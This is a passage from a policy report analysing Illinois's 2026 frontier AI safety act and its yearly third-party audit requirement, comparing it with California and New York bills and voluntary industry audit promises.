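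A compliance audit also would not catch a weak promise that the company kept. If OpenAI's framework had clearly stated from the start that its extra safeguards applied only to highly autonomous models, the Midas Project would have had little basis for its complaint. An auditor who accepted the company's tests could then have given it a clean report, even though GPT-5.3-Codex would have had the same safeguards.

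Some of the delay is avoidable. Schwab proposes requiring an outside assessment within a set period after any critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena think auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an event like the Hugging Face attack. Under the present laws' definition of an incident, that attack would not have triggered an assessment either, so the rule would need a wider definition.

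## Why did Illinois keep an audit requirement?

Illinois probably kept its audit requirement because leading developers supported the bill containing it and legislators responded to objections by rewriting the clause instead of deleting it. The act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Its rules on conflicts of interest and publication are stricter than those in the clause California deleted from SB 53. But the auditor will mostly check whether each developer kept promises it wrote for itself.

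### A late addition

The bill's Senate sponsor, Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) on February 3 without an audit requirement. She followed SB 53 so closely that a provision on incident reports still referred to "the State of California". The official summary of a similar House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, doesn't mention audits either.

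Other Illinois legislators had already proposed audit requirements. Daniel Didech's earlier House bill included a yearly audit requirement, and he later became the House sponsor of the bill that passed. The news aggregator Particle News describes another proposal, SB 3261, which would have required outside audits of developers' plans for public safety and child protection.

On May 11, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text of SB 315, which had been idle since April 2025, and added an audit requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, 16 days after the amendment. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that all five votes against the bill came from Republican senators. The Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored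 it.

### What the auditor must check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have little to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until 2029.

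The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The text therefore fits the narrower reading of the audit's scope better than Levi and colleagues' reading.

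The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from American accounting for the rules for auditing financial statements. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such experts.

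Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could also audit it. A developer may use the same auditor indefinitely.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The report must cover:

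- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with the explanation for each and recommendations for improvement;
- the company's internal controls, including the authority it gives to senior staff responsible for compliance;
- who took part in the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed such conflicts;
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

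The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The House did not amend the text the Senate passed. Only the attorney general can sue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although SB 1047 would have set one.

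The Illinois clause combines features of the three clauses that California and New York did not enact:

| | Illinois act | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | RAISE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2028 | 2026 | 2030 | 90 days after becoming law |
| What the auditor checks | Substantial compliance with duties on frameworks, reports and public statements | All the developer's safety duties, including reasonable care | Substantial compliance with the developer's own protocol, and its clarity | All the developer's safety duties, including appropriate safeguards |
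| Rules on conflicts of interest | No financial interest either way, and no fee tied to the result | Left to state regulations | None | None |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A redacted report | Anonymised, combined findings | A redacted report |
| What the attorney general sees | A redacted report | The full report on request | A summary | The full report on request |
| Maximum fine for skipping a first audit | $1 million | Usually none, unless harm followed | $100,000 if the violation was knowing | 5 per cent of spending on training computation |

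The hypothetical company that tested a model five weeks older than the one it released would have violated its framework, and therefore Section 10. But the auditor would have to report the violation only if it was material. If the auditor thought the later training had changed the model little, the public report might not mention the violation.

If a company promised only "appropriate testing", the Illinois auditor would not have to report that the promise was too vague to check. SB 53's July clause would have required such a report, as would Didech's earlier Illinois bill, which also required auditors to report "ambiguous compliance".

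The Illinois audit is in one respect broader than SB 53's would have been. The ban on misleading statements is in Section 10, so the auditor also has to consider what the company has told the public. The auditor would therefore review the vague claim about help from outside experts in the earlier example.

### Did legislators weaken the clause?

Legislators weakened some parts of the audit clause and strengthened others. The first version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), resembled the clauses in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. It required an audit from January 2027 and required the auditor to follow unspecified "best practices", but it had no rule on financial interests.

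Edly-Allen replaced it on May 19 with a second text of the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contained the final audit clause. The new clause postponed the first audits by a year and required the auditor to report only material deviations, rather than any instance of noncompliance it identified.

The most serious loss was in the state's access to the audit report. The first draft let the attorney general and the emergency management agency read it with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The final text also lets the developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must explain each redaction as far as those concerns permit, but officials who see only the redacted copy can't easily tell whether the explanation is honest. The attorney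 general might still obtain the full report in an investigation.

The second draft also let developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on the company's premises. These limits protect sensitive material, such as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. But professional auditing standards normally require auditors to keep evidence supporting their conclusions, which may be difficult if they can't copy the test logs or take notes on them. The act doesn't explain how to reconcile the limits with those standards.

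However, the second draft added the requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and methods, as well as the public summary and the 30-day deadline for publication. Later amendments did not change the audit clause. The last of them, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 21, only removed two sentences about companies that modify another developer's model.

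CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audit. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. The article doesn't specify who asked for which change, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic sought the restrictions on the state's access.

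### What the companies and trade groups said

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to CBS News. Neither company's published statement on the bill specifically addresses audits. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, praised the bill's "enforceable accountability" after the House vote and said he hoped other states would build on it.

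Anthropic's other policy work is better evidence of its view. The company testified for SB 3261, which also included outside audits, according to Particle News. In June it called for mandatory third-party testing, although its letter supporting SB 53 the year before had not mentioned the audit.

OpenAI talked mostly about consistency between states. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could advance "aligned frameworks" and help create a national direction. OpenAI still supported the Illinois law, even though it was less aligned with the other two states' laws because it required an audit and they did not.

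In the same session, OpenAI backed a different bill, SB 3444. It would have shielded developers from lawsuits over critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not act intentionally or recklessly. In Fortune (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil called that approach "pretty indefensible". An OpenAI spokesperson said it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill.

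TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected to the audit after the rewrite added a reference to auditing standards. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on May 20, a day after the rewrite, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards, certifications or clear rules.

Her complaint is only partly convincing. Deciding whether a deviation is material and assessing internal controls both take judgment. But Illinois does not require the auditor to decide whether the company's safety framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, which is the most subjective decision.

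Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward but wanted outsiders to help judge when models were ready for release.

### Why the clause survived

Didech gave the only detailed public reason for keeping the audit requirement. He said that House legal staff and a working group of legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could. "We were comfortable keeping it in the bill", he said. The availability of auditors can't be the whole explanation, though, because California's privacy committee had also expected an auditing industry to develop, and the audit requirement was still removed from SB 53.

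The developers' position is a more convincing explanation for the difference between the two states. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with other rules in place of California's. In 2026, it supported the Illinois bill, which had included an audit requirement since its first substantive draft. When the companies that will pay for an audit support the bill, legislators can more easily dismiss a trade group's warning that the audit is unworkable. The companies may have accepted the audit without wanting it, because the rest of the bill resembled laws they already had to follow.

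The delay to 2028 probably made the audit requirement easier to accept, but a late start was not enough on its own, since SB 53's audit requirement was removed even though it would not have started until 2030.

The California and New York laws also helped, because they meant Illinois legislators did not have to defend the whole idea of regulating frontier developers. California's law was already in force, and New York's would be by January. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. According to Dougherty, they estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. But wanting a common standard was also a reason to copy California exactly and leave the audit out. Hochul had used SB 53 as her starting point in New York, and the audit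 did not return there.

Pritzker may have been more willing than Newsom to sign a bill with an audit requirement. At the signing, he said many politicians in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profited from a lack of regulation. His office had also signalled that it opposed giving large technology companies a full shield from liability. Unlike Wiener, Edly-Allen had no earlier veto to worry about. Still, no public statement shows that Pritzker asked for the audit or would have refused to sign a bill without it.

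The mood among legislators, and perhaps the public, had probably changed too. Didech pointed to an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility and to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release publicly. The unanimous House vote suggests that few legislators saw a political risk in supporting the bill. The attack on Hugging Face cannot have influenced them, because it came to light ten days after Pritzker signed the act.

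Illinois legislators also made changes more publicly than California's did. When a problem came up, they changed the clause in a published amendment, and a committee considered the new text the next day. California's Appropriations Committee removed the audit requirement from its state's bill without taking testimony on the deletion. At a public hearing, somebody has to defend the decision, though that doesn't guarantee that an audit requirement will survive.

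### Which objections did Illinois answer?

Illinois answered the objection about cost most fully. The act covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which even an expensive audit would be a small part of their spending, although the act doesn't limit what an auditor may charge. These developers must also share the state's cost of administering the act, through fees to the emergency management agency, so Illinois avoided the budget problem that California legislators faced with SB 53.

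The Illinois act partly addresses the complaint about standards by referring auditors to accounting standards for their general method. But it doesn't define a material deviation or require anyone to write detailed rules for AI audits, so auditors may have to decide for themselves which deviations are material.

Legislators mostly put off deciding who will perform the audits. The act leaves nearly 18 months between the signing and the first audits, but creates no register or licence for auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, praised the law and raised the same question. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. If several did so in 2027, auditors would gain some practice and developers would learn which records they lack.

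Illinois only partly addressed auditor independence. Its ban on financial interests excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it after a critical report. Illinois also did not require the more ambitious audit of adequacy that Wisor hopes will come later.

### After the signing

The audit clause does not appear to have been challenged in court or amended by early December 2026. The act leaves the details of audits to auditors and their professional standards, so few audit rules are still to come. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. The public should then know which companies to expect audit reports from a year before the audit requirement begins.

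Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act also prevents Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves. Chicago, for example, could not require a stricter audit. This gave developers some of the uniformity they wanted, at least within the state.

Congress is a greater threat to the audit requirement. Levi and colleagues point out that Illinois passed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations concerning third-party audits. It might have blocked the Illinois requirement before the first audit, depending on how a court interpreted "new". Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would instead preserve more protective state laws.

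Illinois prepared for a federal law in Section 17 of its act. A developer may follow a designated federal law instead of the Illinois rules, but only if that law also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal audits must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. (That is a little odd, because incident reporting is outside Section 10, so the Illinois audit does not clearly cover it.)

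The May 11 draft let a federal law replace only the rules on incident reporting, so the audit duty would have remained. The later text extended this option to the whole act and added comparable audits as a condition. Section 17 does not restrict Congress, however, and an express federal ban on state audit requirements would still override the Illinois act.

### The promises of September 2026

Developers also voluntarily promised outside checks. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

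An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff might notice a skipped test before a model's release, while a yearly auditor might not find it until a year later. But without a legal duty, the company can decide what the evaluator may see and publish, and it can end the arrangement. Illinois gives the auditor a right of access and requires publication even when the findings are embarrassing.

A company could make its promise more binding by writing it into its safety framework. California could then fine the company for breaking it, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check whether the evaluators were there. The company could still withdraw the promise by revising the framework.

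The second promise came on September 29, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

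The accord may lead companies to hire auditors before Illinois requires them to, and a company that publicly breaks a promise made to the president could face political consequences. But no attorney general can fine a company just for failing to hire the auditor it promised under the accord, while Illinois could fine a company up to $1 million the first time it fails to hire one. In either case, a company that falsely claimed to have been audited might be sued for deception.

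An audit under the accord might also meet Illinois's audit requirement in 2028 if the auditor had the required expertise and no financial interest in the company, and if the report had the required contents.

### Audit proposals in other states

Latham & Watkins (2026) write that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law". Dougherty reports that New York required a single audit when a developer became large enough for the state's law to apply, but neither the RAISE Act that Hochul signed nor the amended version contains an audit requirement.

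New York could still follow Illinois. Gounardes's May 2026 bill would go further than the Illinois act by having the state accredit verifiers, giving officials access to the unredacted report and creating a duty to point out vague promises.

The Illinois act reduces but does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Utah legislators are discussing the same conflict while they decide whether Doug Fiefia's planned bill should require audits.
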